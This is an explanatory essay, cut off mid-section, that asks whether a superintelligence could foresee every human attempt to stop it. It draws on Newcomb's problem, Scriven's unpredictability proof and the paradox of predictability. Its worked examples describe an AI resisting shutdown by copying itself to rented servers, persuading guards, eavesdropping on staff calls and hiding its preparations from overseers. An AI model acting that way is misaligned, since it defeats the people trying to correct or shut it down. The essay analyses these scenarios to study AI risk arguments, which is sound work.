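# Could a superintelligence anticipate every human response? Whether the thought experiment is coherent

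## What the thought experiment assumes

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI imagine such a system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human interests, and then ask what people could do about it. If someone suggests cutting the power, the person telling the story replies that the AI foresaw this and copied itself elsewhere. If someone suggests keeping it on a computer with no network connection, the storyteller replies that the AI foresaw that too and has already talked one of its keepers into helping. The storyteller gives the same kind of reply to the suggestion that people could deceive the AI by playing along while they prepare to shut it down.

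The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a modest version of this reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He wrote that trying to switch the machine off will fail because a superintelligent entity "will already have thought of that possibility", and he compared the attempt to beating the Go program AlphaGo simply by putting stones on the right squares. In the New York Times that year, Russell (2019) made a stronger claim, that the machine "will anticipate all the ways in which a human might interfere". A machine could easily think of the off switch, as everyone does, without anticipating every other way to interfere. Russell was writing for newspaper readers, and his main argument, that machines with badly specified objectives are dangerous, may not depend on the word "all".

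Taken literally, though, the sentence describes a perfect predictor, an agent that forecasts every human response correctly and early enough to act on the forecast. This idea can preoccupy people who do not quite believe it. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalled being gripped by the idea of a machine whose abilities people could neither imagine nor counter, although he would have put its probability well below 50 percent.

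### Two older predictors

Imaginary forecasters of this kind predate AI. In his 1814 philosophical essay on probabilities, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that every event, including acts of will, follows necessarily from the previous state of the universe. He then imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all this information. For such a mind "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace was explaining why people need probability. He thought that chance is a name for ignorance, and that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's. Astronomy, in his view, gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence, and humans would always remain infinitely far from it. He did not say where the intelligence would be, but a superintelligence would have to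 be inside the universe it forecasts. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) asks what happens to the demon in that position, where it might have to announce a forecast to a device built to do the opposite of whatever is forecast.

The other predictor comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Nozick restated it in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, written for Martin Gardner's magazine column in 1974. A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the Being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both or let some random event decide. The Being fills the boxes before you choose whether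 to take the second box or both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Some readers hoped to let the Being see them settle on one box and then change their minds at the last moment. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor, which is also the storyteller's answer to people who plan to deceive an AI.

### What the AI has to get right

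The AI in the shutdown story has a harder job than either the demon or Newcomb's Being. The demon knows the future but does nothing with it. Newcomb's Being acts on its forecast, but only by filling a box or leaving it empty, and the forecast stays hidden until the choice has been made. The assumption that the AI succeeds has four parts.

The AI has to know enough about people and their surroundings to predict, above all, what a person would do if it took a given action or said a given thing. Records of past behaviour supply this knowledge only in part. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out that nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment B would have fared under treatment A, and that collecting more data of the same kind would not fill this gap. In their survey example, if 2 percent of voters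 answer a poll and the pollster assumes nothing about the rest, a candidate's support could lie anywhere in a range 98 percentage points wide. Different data or a sound assumption would narrow the range, and the thought experiment assumes the AI has one or the other. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concerns people forecasting AI systems, but the same difficulty applies to an AI forecasting people, because two different models of an agent can both fit its observed behaviour and still predict different responses to a new intervention.

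The AI also has to finish the computation in time. Every known forecaster works by bounded prediction, which means forecasting with limited data, computation, accuracy and reach into the future. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 (quoted by Dominitz and Manski) that limits on people's "computational and predictive ability" leave them with only a crude approximation to the rationality of game theory. A superintelligence would have wider limits. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) adopts a generous definition that allows the machine arbitrarily large amounts of computation and memory, but still keeps it subject to physical law.

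The forecast must also remain accurate after people react to it. People who suspect that an AI is predicting them may change course, even if they never see the forecast. They might notice, for example, that the AI has rented servers to prepare for a power cut. This part can fail even if the AI's knowledge and speed are superb. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an AI that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment. It gives three reasons why modelling other people's adaptations would not solve the problem, and they match the parts discussed so far quite closely. First, the data contain no precedent for a world with a powerful new AI. Second, the joint behaviour of many different people and institutions has too many possible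 states to compute, and the usual shortcut of treating everyone else as a fixed part of the environment ignores the adaptation that the AI needs to forecast. Third, people respond to being predicted.

Finally, the AI needs an effective reply. A chess player can see checkmate coming two moves ahead and have no way to stop it. Foresight also matters more for some replies than for others. If the AI plans to persuade a guard, it needs to predict how the guard will react, and Heninger and Johnson suggest that manipulation is harder when human responses are hard to predict. Other replies need less foresight. A reader commenting on *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong observed that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes. A reply may even succeed for reasons other than the AI's cleverness. IBTimes UK's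 *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported a talk in which Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, said that shutting a machine off is not necessarily easy once people depend on it.

### How much prediction

Claims that an AI could "anticipate" people vary widely in strength. The weakest is that it forecasts people better than any human can. If the best human forecasters predicted a certain kind of decision correctly 55% of the time, an AI that was right 60% of the time would meet this standard.

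A stronger claim is that the AI's probabilities are also calibrated, so that when it gives a 30 percent chance that someone will refuse an order, people refuse about 30 percent of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that three in ten guards refuse such orders can quote 30 percent for every guard and be calibrated without knowing which guards will refuse. The claim must therefore be that the AI is calibrated and also better than human forecasters at distinguishing people who will refuse from those who won't. Heninger and Johnson make a similar distinction for chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. It is sometimes possible to predict the statistics of such a system's motion reliably, but not what it will do in a particular case.

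A still stronger claim is that the AI can correctly predict what a particular person will do on a particular occasion. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calls an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If the AI knows only that the night guard will not call the police, the guard is weakly predictable, and that might be all the AI needs.

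The strongest version of the thought experiment assumes a perfect predictor, one that is right about every choice by everyone. Even a very accurate predictor can fall far short of this. If each forecast has a 99.9 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 forecasts are all right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. For 10,000 forecasts, it is below one in twenty thousand.

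A thought experiment can feature a nearly infallible predictor even when its reasoning requires only a mediocre one. Newcomb's problem is an example. Let p be the probability that the Being predicts correctly. Taking only the second box then yields $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both yields $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and concluded that they would take one box even if the Being were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Those who take both boxes reject the method because, they argue, the choice cannot change what the box already holds.

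### A counter for every response, or one plan for all of them

The claim that the AI has a counter to every human response sounds like the claim that it has one plan that beats every response, but the two are different. Suppose the AI can run either on the laboratory's own machines or on rented machines elsewhere, but not on both, and people can either cut the laboratory's power or close the rented accounts. The AI can counter either action by running on the machines that action doesn't affect, but neither choice of machines works against both actions.

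| | People cut the laboratory's power | People close the rented accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs in the laboratory | AI fails | AI succeeds |
| AI runs on rented machines | AI succeeds | AI fails |

Each column contains a success, so the AI has a counter to each response, but neither row contains only successes, so no single plan beats both. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a notation for this difference. Let w(c, s) be the result of plan c against response s, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The worst result when the AI uses the best plan for each response is min over s of max over c of w(c, s) = 1. The best result a single plan can guarantee is max over c of min over s of w(c, s) = 0. The second quantity can never exceed the first, but it can be smaller, as it is here.

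Whether the AI in this table needs a forecast depends on who moves first. If people act first and the AI can still switch machines afterwards, it can see what they do and then choose. If it has to commit itself first, having a counter to each response doesn't help unless it knows which response is coming. Russell's two images illustrate the two cases. AlphaGo answers stones that are already on the board. The "pre-emptive steps" in his newspaper article come before anyone has moved, so they require either a forecast or a plan that works whichever response people choose. The AI would have such a plan here if it could run in both places at once and people could take only one of the two measures.

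The AI needs only a plan that is good enough in every state of the world. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, called situations with a single best decision rule "rare and uninteresting", because the best action usually differs from one state to another. He meant a rule that no other rule improves on in any state, so his remark does not settle how often good-enough plans exist.

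Both claims also depend on what counts as "every response". The decision theory that Dominitz and Manski describe requires the decision maker to list the possible states in advance, and a list that is too short can make a good action look inferior. Gardner's readers proposed responses that such a list could miss. One proposed taking only the box with the $1,000. Another would sell the contents, whatever they were, to a bystander for $10,000 before choosing. A third imagined bringing a device that scans the boxes, and called this a choice that the Being had not anticipated. Nozick asked, "What prevents the Being from taking this into account?"

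### Three questions about coherence

Calling the all-foreseeing AI incoherent may mean that the idea contradicts itself, that nothing in the physical world could match it, or that it does not help the argument in which it appears. The same ambiguity appears in the letters Gardner received about Newcomb's problem. Of the 148 correspondents, 13 thought the problem's conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more held that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a logical contradiction.

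If the thought experiment contained a contradiction, it would be incoherent whatever the laws of nature are. One objection of this kind was that near-certain prediction of decisions rules out free will, and therefore the real choice that the puzzle assumes. Nozick found this argument hard to assess, because choices seem to be exactly what the Being predicts.

If the Being is physically impossible, it can't exist in our universe, but the idea of it is still consistent. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected that the Being would have to know about every light signal that will reach your eyes before you choose, which would require gathering information faster than light travels. Even a fixed future may be unpredictable. Nozick remarked that events might follow laws that are not recursive, which roughly means that no step-by-step procedure could work out their consequences.

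How useful the thought experiment is depends on the argument it supports. Newcomb's Being can be pure fantasy and still set two principles of rational choice against each other. An argument about catastrophic risk is about what might actually happen, so it cannot rest on a premise that physics forbids. But it may not need a superintelligence that anticipates every response. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that an ordinary player facing the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The player makes this forecast about the machine without being able to spot its errors in advance, and the example does not show how much of the player's own play Stockfish has to foresee.

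## The view that perfect prediction of people contradicts itself

Someone who hears a forecast of her own behaviour can often make it false by doing something else. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) used this fact to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He began with public forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's "Dewey will win", and noticed that a forecast can also defeat itself without being announced. If an insurance agent turns down a driver because of his terrible record, the driver can see what the agent expects and may start to drive more carefully. Someone who knows everything the predictor knows about her can work out the forecast without even this hint, so keeping it secret does not stop her from making it false.

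### Scriven's proof

Call the predictor P and the person C. C has to choose one of n options, and I stands for everything P has to go on, including general laws and methods of inference as well as facts about C. Scriven assumes that:

1. C chooses rationally among at least two options, is able to carry out any of them, and must pick one.
2. C cares more about falsifying P's prediction than about which option she gets. Let v(k) be the worth to her of option k when P has predicted it, and let u be the extra worth of choosing something P did not predict. Then u > max over k of v(k) − min over k of v(k).
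3. C knows that P is working from I, and she can calculate whatever I implies about her choice before she has to make it.

A guard who values staying at his post at 10 and leaving it at 6 illustrates what the second condition requires. If he values surprising the predictor at more than 4, he will leave when he is predicted to stay, even though he would otherwise prefer to stay.

Now suppose that I implies that C will choose option m, and that she does choose it. C can draw the same inference from I, so she knows that P expects m. Every other option is now worth more to her and she can take one, so she does not choose m, which contradicts the supposition. So for any option, either I does not imply that C will choose it, or I implies this and is wrong. Scriven also stated the limiting case in which P and C both know everything there is to know about C. True information cannot imply anything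 false, so this knowledge would yield no prediction of her choice.

P can still be right by luck, since the proof excludes only predictions that P has good reason to trust. An onlooker can also predict that C will do something other than what P expects. If C has two options, the onlooker then knows what C will do, but if C has a hundred, this rules out only one. C may also want to prove the onlooker wrong, but Scriven noted that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once.

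Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the possible objection that the proof assumes its conclusion, because a person about whom P really knew everything would be unable to defy the prediction. Somebody with no special knowledge guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024. He concluded that a person can respond to "you will do A" by doing B, which he called "a fairly trivial feat". A programmer could easily build a computer that does the same, so the proof does not depend on anything special about human minds.

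The second condition is harder to meet when people are trying to stop an AI, because they usually have no wish to falsify forecasts for its own sake. If the AI predicts that they will cut the power and has no defence, they should still cut it. They do have Scriven's motive to falsify the prediction when the AI's defence works against one response but not another, as with the AI that can run in the laboratory or on rented machines but not both. If that AI must choose first, people succeed exactly when it has predicted wrongly. Scriven thought such situations were common in "cards, business, love, and war".

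### The Compatibility Premise

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson called C the avoider, another name for a counterpredictive agent, which is a person or device that does the opposite of any prediction it learns of. They rejected many people's first response to Scriven, that P should work out its forecast and then reverse it, because the avoider can copy the reversal too. However often P changes its forecast, the avoider needs to copy only the final one.

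Their own objection concerns the amount of calculation. If the predictor fails because it runs out of time, this shows only that it was too slow, and a better one might have succeeded. To prove that a choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a predictor that knows all the relevant facts and laws, makes no mistakes and has enough time and memory to finish. He also needs an avoider who finishes her own calculation, because otherwise she never learns which prediction to falsify. Scriven stated that the avoider must finish but overlooked that the predictor must too. These requirements may conflict, since the amount each has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates.

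Let p be the amount of calculation available to the predictor and a the amount available to the avoider. The predictor needs at least f(a) to finish predicting this avoider, and the avoider needs at least g(p) to copy this predictor. Scriven's proof works only if some pair of amounts satisfies both p ≥ f(a) and a ≥ g(p). Lewis and Richardson called this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise. It fails if, for example, each side must work through everything the other does and then take one more step. Then f(a) = a + 1 and g(p) = p + 1, so p and a would each have to be larger than the other. The premise holds if shortcuts reduce the work to f(a) = 10 + a/2 and g(p) = 10 + p/2, because both sides can then finish with 20 steps each.

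Lewis and Richardson illustrated the two possibilities with diagrams that plot the predictor's amount of calculation on the vertical axis and the avoider's on the horizontal. Each diagram has one region where the predictor finishes its calculation and another where the avoider finishes. In the first diagram, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both sides can calculate a great deal, and Scriven's proof applies in that overlap. In the second, the regions don't overlap, so at least one side always fails to finish. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is right, because the avoider never works out which prediction to falsify. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess, and the avoider escapes prediction unless the guess happens to be right.

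They found no reason to think that the first diagram is the correct one, and they took the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject the premise. The second point will not persuade anyone who already finds the conclusion plausible. But the burden is on Scriven, because the proof he offered has a gap.

The Compatibility Premise is easy to accept by accident, because "both sides can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It may mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough. Lewis and Richardson accepted both claims. It may also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider can both finish against each other, which is what the premise requires. The first meaning doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger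 than the other.

So part of Scriven's result survives, namely that for any predictor, there is some possible avoider it cannot predict. His stronger claim, that some possible avoider defeats every possible predictor, does not follow, just as an AI with a counter to every response need not have one plan that beats them all. Lewis and Richardson also rejected a version of the stronger claim in which the avoider can calculate without limit, and so can postpone her choice until she has copied the prediction or discovered that the predictor will never finish. They replied that if an avoider can be unlimited, a predictor can be too. Neither would then stop before finishing, and if one finished, the other could eventually finish as well, so the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

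### An AI that calculates more than people do

A superintelligence that computes far more than the people it predicts would probably be in the part of the diagram where only the predictor finishes its reasoning. Scriven's third condition fails there, because people cannot reproduce the AI's reasoning before they have to act. Scriven partly anticipated this. He counted a new method of inference as new information, and he held that a predictor with a mysterious skill can succeed only while nobody understands that skill.

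He also described how a predictor could correctly predict a counterpredictive person. She must wrongly believe that she knows everything the predictor knows about her, the information she thinks it has must imply a definite forecast, and the predictor must know enough to work out how she will react to that forecast. Suppose the staff of a laboratory believe that an AI can read their email but not hear their phone calls. Their emails indicate that they will cut the power on Monday, so they agree by phone to cut it on Sunday instead. If the AI is listening to the calls, it will predict Sunday.

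The AI would need good data as well as enough calculation. Lewis and Richardson assumed that both sides know all the relevant facts and laws, so that only the calculation is in doubt. Without that assumption, a fast AI with poor data could finish its calculation and still be wrong. People might also get help reproducing the forecast, perhaps from another AI, which would move them toward the part of the diagram where the avoider finishes. Scriven similarly suggested that a counterpredictive person could employ observers to study her own behaviour.

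People could learn from the AI's successes too. Scriven pointed out that once a predictor acts on its forecasts, its opponents may realise that it knows more than they thought. They can then improve their guess about its forecasts or start choosing at random. He concluded that a predictor with secret knowledge should hold it back until using it would bring a very large gain. If an AI followed this advice, people could learn little from its earlier behaviour about how well it could predict them.

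Scriven briefly considered God as the predictor and argued that God could know what people will do only by keeping them from knowing what he knows or by taking away their capacity to want to prove him wrong. An AI would have the same two options, and superior computing power makes the first much easier, because people may be unable to work out the forecast even if they have all the data. The surviving result is that, for any given AI, some possible avoider could escape its predictions, but this avoider may need more computing power than any human has.

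### Forecasts that reach the person they are about

In Scriven's version, C has to work out the forecast, but in Ismael's simpler version the predictor has to reveal it. Her counterpredictive device is a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when someone feeds it "green". A machine that knows the laws of a deterministic universe, and the complete state of that universe at some past time, has to predict which light will flash, and its answer is fed into the box. Determinism seems to guarantee that the machine can answer correctly, while the wiring of the box guarantees that the answer is wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Extra speed does not help the machine, because the box flashes only after it receives the prediction.

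The wiring does not by itself produce a contradiction. Ismael compares the case to the story of a man who travels back in time to kill his grandfather and must fail somehow, for example by slipping. Similarly, either the machine's answer will be wrong, the box will not receive it, or the box will break. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst therefore grants that the puzzle is "not really a paradox", but he thinks it calls for an explanation of why a correct answer, its delivery to the box and a working box cannot occur together.

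The machine's calculation loops because, to predict the box, it has to predict what it will tell the box, and each time it settles on an answer it has to revise it. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a computer that simulates a sealed room containing itself and a row of dominoes. Before the dominoes finish falling, the computer has to move a block into one of two slots to indicate whether the last domino will fall. In the slot that means "it will fall", the block props the domino up. The simulation stops when it reaches the computer's move, because the move depends on a result the computer has not yet calculated. If the computer assumes either outcome and continues, it calculates the opposite one, so repeating the calculation only makes the answer alternate.

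An AI that has to act on its forecasts can end up in the same position without announcing anything. Suppose the AI that can run in only one place expects a power cut and moves to the rented machines. People see it move and close the rented accounts. If it had stayed in the laboratory, they would have seen that and cut the power. The AI's choice of machines reveals its forecast, and people respond to it as the box responds to the word "red". If the AI has to move first, in view of people who can still choose either measure, it can't both act on a forecast and be right, however intelligent it is. It could escape by hiding the move or by moving too late for people to respond, because they then couldn't use its forecast against it.

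Ismael expects such effects to be negligible in forecasts of the tides in New Zealand and severe in forecasts of people. For example, election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and investors act on one another's predictions. Her examples show that people react to forecasts, but not that they usually do the opposite of what was forecast. A forecast may also remain true after people react to it, which is part of the case that perfect prediction is consistent.

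### Predictors inside and outside the universe

The paradox disappears if the predictor is outside the universe it predicts, a point Dorst takes from a 2010 discussion of the puzzle. An observer outside a deterministic universe who knew its laws and initial state could predict everything in it, including that the machine will predict "green" and that the box will then flash red. Nobody can feed the observer's forecast into the box, because that forecast is not an event in the universe. But the box does react to the machine's forecast, and no predictor inside the universe could predict everything if devices like the box receive its forecasts.

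This exposes a flaw in Scriven's limiting case, where he concluded that complete knowledge of a counterpredictive person would imply no prediction at all. In a deterministic universe, the complete facts do imply what she will do, and an outside observer could work it out. A predictor inside the universe, as a superintelligence would be, cannot tell her that conclusion and be right, because the facts would then include a different statement and she would choose differently.

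Philosophers disagree about why an inside predictor must fail. Ismael argues that it can never learn the complete state of the universe. In Newtonian physics, it could collect facts forever and still be unable to infer that nothing else exists, and one overlooked object could exert a force that changes the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences that reach the box before it flashes could not have reached the predictor by the time it made its forecast. For a forecast one second ahead, they could come from up to about 300,000 kilometres further away. Fredericks raised this limit against Newcomb's Being. It rules out certainty, but it would hardly affect an AI's prediction of whether a guard will stay at his post for the next second.

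Dorst objects that Ismael's explanation depends on what the predictor can know, while the puzzle requires only that its information be correct. If the predictor filled the gaps in its information with guesses that happened to be right, it would be calculating from the true state and the true laws, and the box would still falsify its answer. In his example, Avi makes an educated guess about the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey builds a counterpredictive box, calculates from her guess what the box will do, and feeds the result into it. If his calculation is correct and the box works, Avi's guess must have been wrong, however she revised it beforehand. Dorst finds it strange that a box in the future could guarantee that a guess about the past is wrong.

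His own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not force anything to happen. He compares a law to a melody, which depends on notes that the pianist has yet to play. The failed prediction and the box's response are part of what happens, so they help to make the laws different from what the predictor took them to be. As Dorst acknowledges, this explanation requires that the future does not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

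Syrakos disagrees with both of them. He thinks the paradox shows nothing about determinism, because the instructions given to the predictor are impossible to follow. Without the word "predict", the domino task is to put the block where it props up the last domino and have the domino fall, or put it where it gives no support and have the domino stand. Failing at that is no surprise. He also gives a version in algebra. Suppose an outcome x depends on an announcement y according to x = 1 + y, and the announcement must be correct, so y = x. Together the equations require that 0 = 1. Syrakos reached this conclusion even though he would like people to have a freedom that physics does not control.

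Syrakos is right about the source of the impossibility. The algebra fully explains why the announcement fails, although Dorst may still want to know what the failure reveals about laws. Their disagreement matters little for the thought experiment about AI. Both accept that a working counterpredictive device cannot be given a correct forecast of what it will do, and neither gives a reason to think that an AI would fail to predict people who never learn its forecasts.

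### Two short proofs that nothing can predict everything

*Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a computer science blog, discusses a one-page argument by Josef Rukavicka that Laplace's demon cannot exist. Rukavicka imagines asking a device that can predict the future whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening. Whatever it answers, you do the other, so its prediction is wrong.

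The post objects that the device might need more than a day to predict one day ahead, leaving you no answer to defy. It also objects that Rukavicka assumes you are free to do the other thing, which a determinist might deny. This second objection is weak, because the argument can be rebuilt without a person, as one reader of the blog did. A machine that says "no" whenever it hears "yes", and "yes" whenever it hears "no", will defeat a demon that has to answer aloud whether the machine's next word will be "yes". A second reader pointed out that people may not want to defy a true forecast. If the device tells you that you will spend the evening helping your daughter move out of a flooded house, you will probably go and help her. Another suggested that the device might lie, saying "television" because it knows you will then choose the radio.

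So Rukavicka's argument rules out a device that always tells people correctly what they will do before they act, even when they are able and determined to do the opposite. It doesn't rule out a device that withholds its forecasts or one that gives a forecast different from its real one, and the AI in the shutdown story could be either.

David Wolpert's 2008 theorem does not require a person or box that defies predictions. The post describes its proof as a variation on Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs something that differs from every entry on a list. In the summary it quotes, the demon is asked whether the universe will turn out not to be one in which it answers "yes" to that very question. If the demon answers "yes", the universe is one in which it answers "yes", so the correct answer was "no". If it answers "no", the universe is not one in which it answers "yes", so the correct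 answer was "yes". Ismael similarly asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no".

In this form, the theorem rules out a device inside the universe that correctly answers every yes-or-no question about the universe's future, including questions about its own answers. That refutes Laplace's demon if the demon is part of the universe and has to answer. The theorem limits a superintelligence's predictions of people much less, because the question the device can't answer correctly is about the device itself. An AI could be unable to answer such a question about itself and still correctly predict everything every human will ever do.

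The summary also compares the proof to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Syrakos warns against applying this comparison to the paradox of predictability. Turing's theorem concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the box with two lights flashes at a known moment.

Syrakos adds a limit on self-prediction that does not depend on defiance. A computer that simulated its own future in full detail would have to store a complete description of its later memory in its present memory, along with the instructions for the simulation. The later memory would contain a description of a still later one, and so on, so there would never be enough room. An AI that predicts people has to predict itself to some extent, because what people do will depend partly on what the AI does. But it does not have to predict every bit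 of its memory. It could forecast only its own main decisions, just as weather forecasters follow large volumes of air and ignore individual molecules.

### The grade of prediction that each argument refutes

All these arguments are aimed at a perfect predictor, but they rule out different versions of it.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scriven's proof, if the Compatibility Premise is true | Well-founded prediction of a counterpredictive person who can copy the predictor's reasoning in time | Prediction of people who lack the data, the time or the motive |
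| The part that survives Lewis and Richardson's reply | A predictor that no possible avoider could escape | A predictor that no living person can escape |
| Ismael's device | Correct forecasts that reach a working counterpredictive device before it acts | Correct forecasts of the same device when they do not reach it |
| Rukavicka's argument | A device that always answers truthfully, and in time, someone determined to defy it | A device that stays silent or lies |
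| Wolpert's theorem, as the blog post summarises it | A device that correctly answers every question, including those about its own answers | Correct answers to every question about people |
| Syrakos's limit on self-prediction | A computer that simulates its own future in full detail | A rougher forecast of its own decisions |

A perfect predictor is impossible if "every human response" includes what people do after learning the forecast, whatever it says, and at least one counterpredictive person learns the forecasts in time. The weaker claim that an AI can predict a particular person on a particular occasion also fails for that person, but it may hold for everyone else. If such people made up 1 percent of cases and the AI was right about all the others, it would be right at least 99 percent of the time. That may not be accurate enough if the person controlling the switch is in the 1 percent.

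Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions does not always help. Scriven pointed out that a counterpredictive person who learns that she is predicted to do something r percent of the time can do it 100 − r percent of the time. This rule fails when r is 50, because the forecast then comes true. But she could decide to do it every time when the announced figure is 50 percent or lower, and never when it is higher. Over many repetitions, every announced figure would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the AI's forecasts of her behavior could not even be calibrated. None of this counts against the more modest claim that a superintelligence would forecast people better than any human can, because a human forecaster whose predictions reached the same person would do no better.

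## The view that the assumption can be made consistent

The arguments that people can't be predicted perfectly depend on the forecast reaching someone who can use it. A storyteller who accepts them can still keep the all-foreseeing AI by changing what it does with its forecasts. The AI might keep them secret, publish only those that will still be true after people react, or work out how people would respond to each action it could take. The storyteller can also stipulate that the predictor exists, as decision theorists do in Newcomb's problem. Each repair works to some extent but gives something up.

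### Secret forecasts

A counterpredictive person can't defy a forecast she never learns of. Scriven accepted this for anyone who cannot work out the forecast alone: "Secret predictions are still predictions". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises a similar distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954. They called a forecast private if it has no influence on events and public if it can change them. By this definition, an eclipse forecast is private even if every newspaper prints it, because printing it does not affect the moon, and an unannounced forecast is public if it can still change events.

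Scriven's insurance agent revealed his forecast just by turning the driver down. If the company had instead insured the driver and quietly put more money in reserve, it would have acted on the same forecast without affecting his driving. The AI likewise has to hide both its forecast and its preparations.

The example also shows that a forecast can fail without harming whoever acted on it. If the driver becomes careful, the agent was wrong, but the company has lost only the premiums of a customer who turned out to be safe. Similarly, an AI that openly prepares for a power cut may convince people that cutting the power is pointless. Its forecast of a power cut is then false, but the AI is still running. Revealing a forecast endangers the AI only if people have a good response to its preparations, as they do when it can run in only one of two places.

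People may also know that a forecast exists without knowing what it is. Scriven imagined someone who claims to know whether a friend will marry a certain woman. The friend can choose at random, but he would do better to work out the forecast and defy it. If surprising the predictor is worth u to him and he has n options, working out the forecast gains him u/n more on average than choosing at random, which is u/2 with two options and u/100 with a hundred. Hiding the content of a forecast therefore helps the AI most when people have few options.

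Secrecy removes the contradiction, but it costs the AI every reply that people would notice in time and could exploit.

### Forecasts that remain true after publication

Some forecasters have to publish their forecasts, and people may then react to them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes the activity it describes. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered him with a model of prices, and Herbert Simon answered him with a model of elections. Polls may lead voters to support the candidate who is ahead or the one who is behind. Simon's pollster allows for this by looking for a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after people have reacted to it.

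Suppose that publishing a vote share of p for a candidate produces an actual share of 0.40 + 0.25p. If the pollster publishes 40 percent, the candidate gets 50 percent, and if the pollster publishes 60 percent, she gets 55 percent. A forecast comes true if p = 0.40 + 0.25p, so 0.75p = 0.40 and p is about 53.3 percent. Voters react to this forecast as they would to any other, and their reaction produces the share that the pollster published.

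Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why such a forecast exists. The drawing is a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. Forecast and result are equal on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The voters' reaction is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The reaction therefore has to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result also has to stay within limits, as vote shares do. In Syrakos's equation x = 1 + y, the reaction is continuous but has no upper limit, and no announcement comes true.

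Sometimes the fixed point is the probability the event would have had without a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an event whose probability moves towards the forecast. The formula above describes the case where the probability is 53.3 percent without a forecast and moves a quarter of the way towards whatever figure the forecaster announces. An honest private forecast of 53.3 percent therefore remains correct when published. The paper also models a reaction in which confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, for example because a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks assured. If a candidate would have a 90 percent chance of winning without a published forecast, publishing "90 percent" lowers her chance to about 64 percent in this model. Publishing "77.7 percent" lowers it to 77.7 percent, so that forecast is correct.

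A forecaster who knows that a fixed point exists still has to find it. One method is to publish a forecast, observe the result and publish that result as the next forecast. In the election example, the successive forecasts might be 40, 50, 52.5 and 53.1 percent, with the error shrinking to a quarter of its size each time. If the actual share were 1 − p, the fixed point would be 50 percent, but a pollster who started at 40 would alternate between 40 and 60 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar 2020 theorem for machine learning. Under certain conditions on how the system measures its errors, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to each new version.

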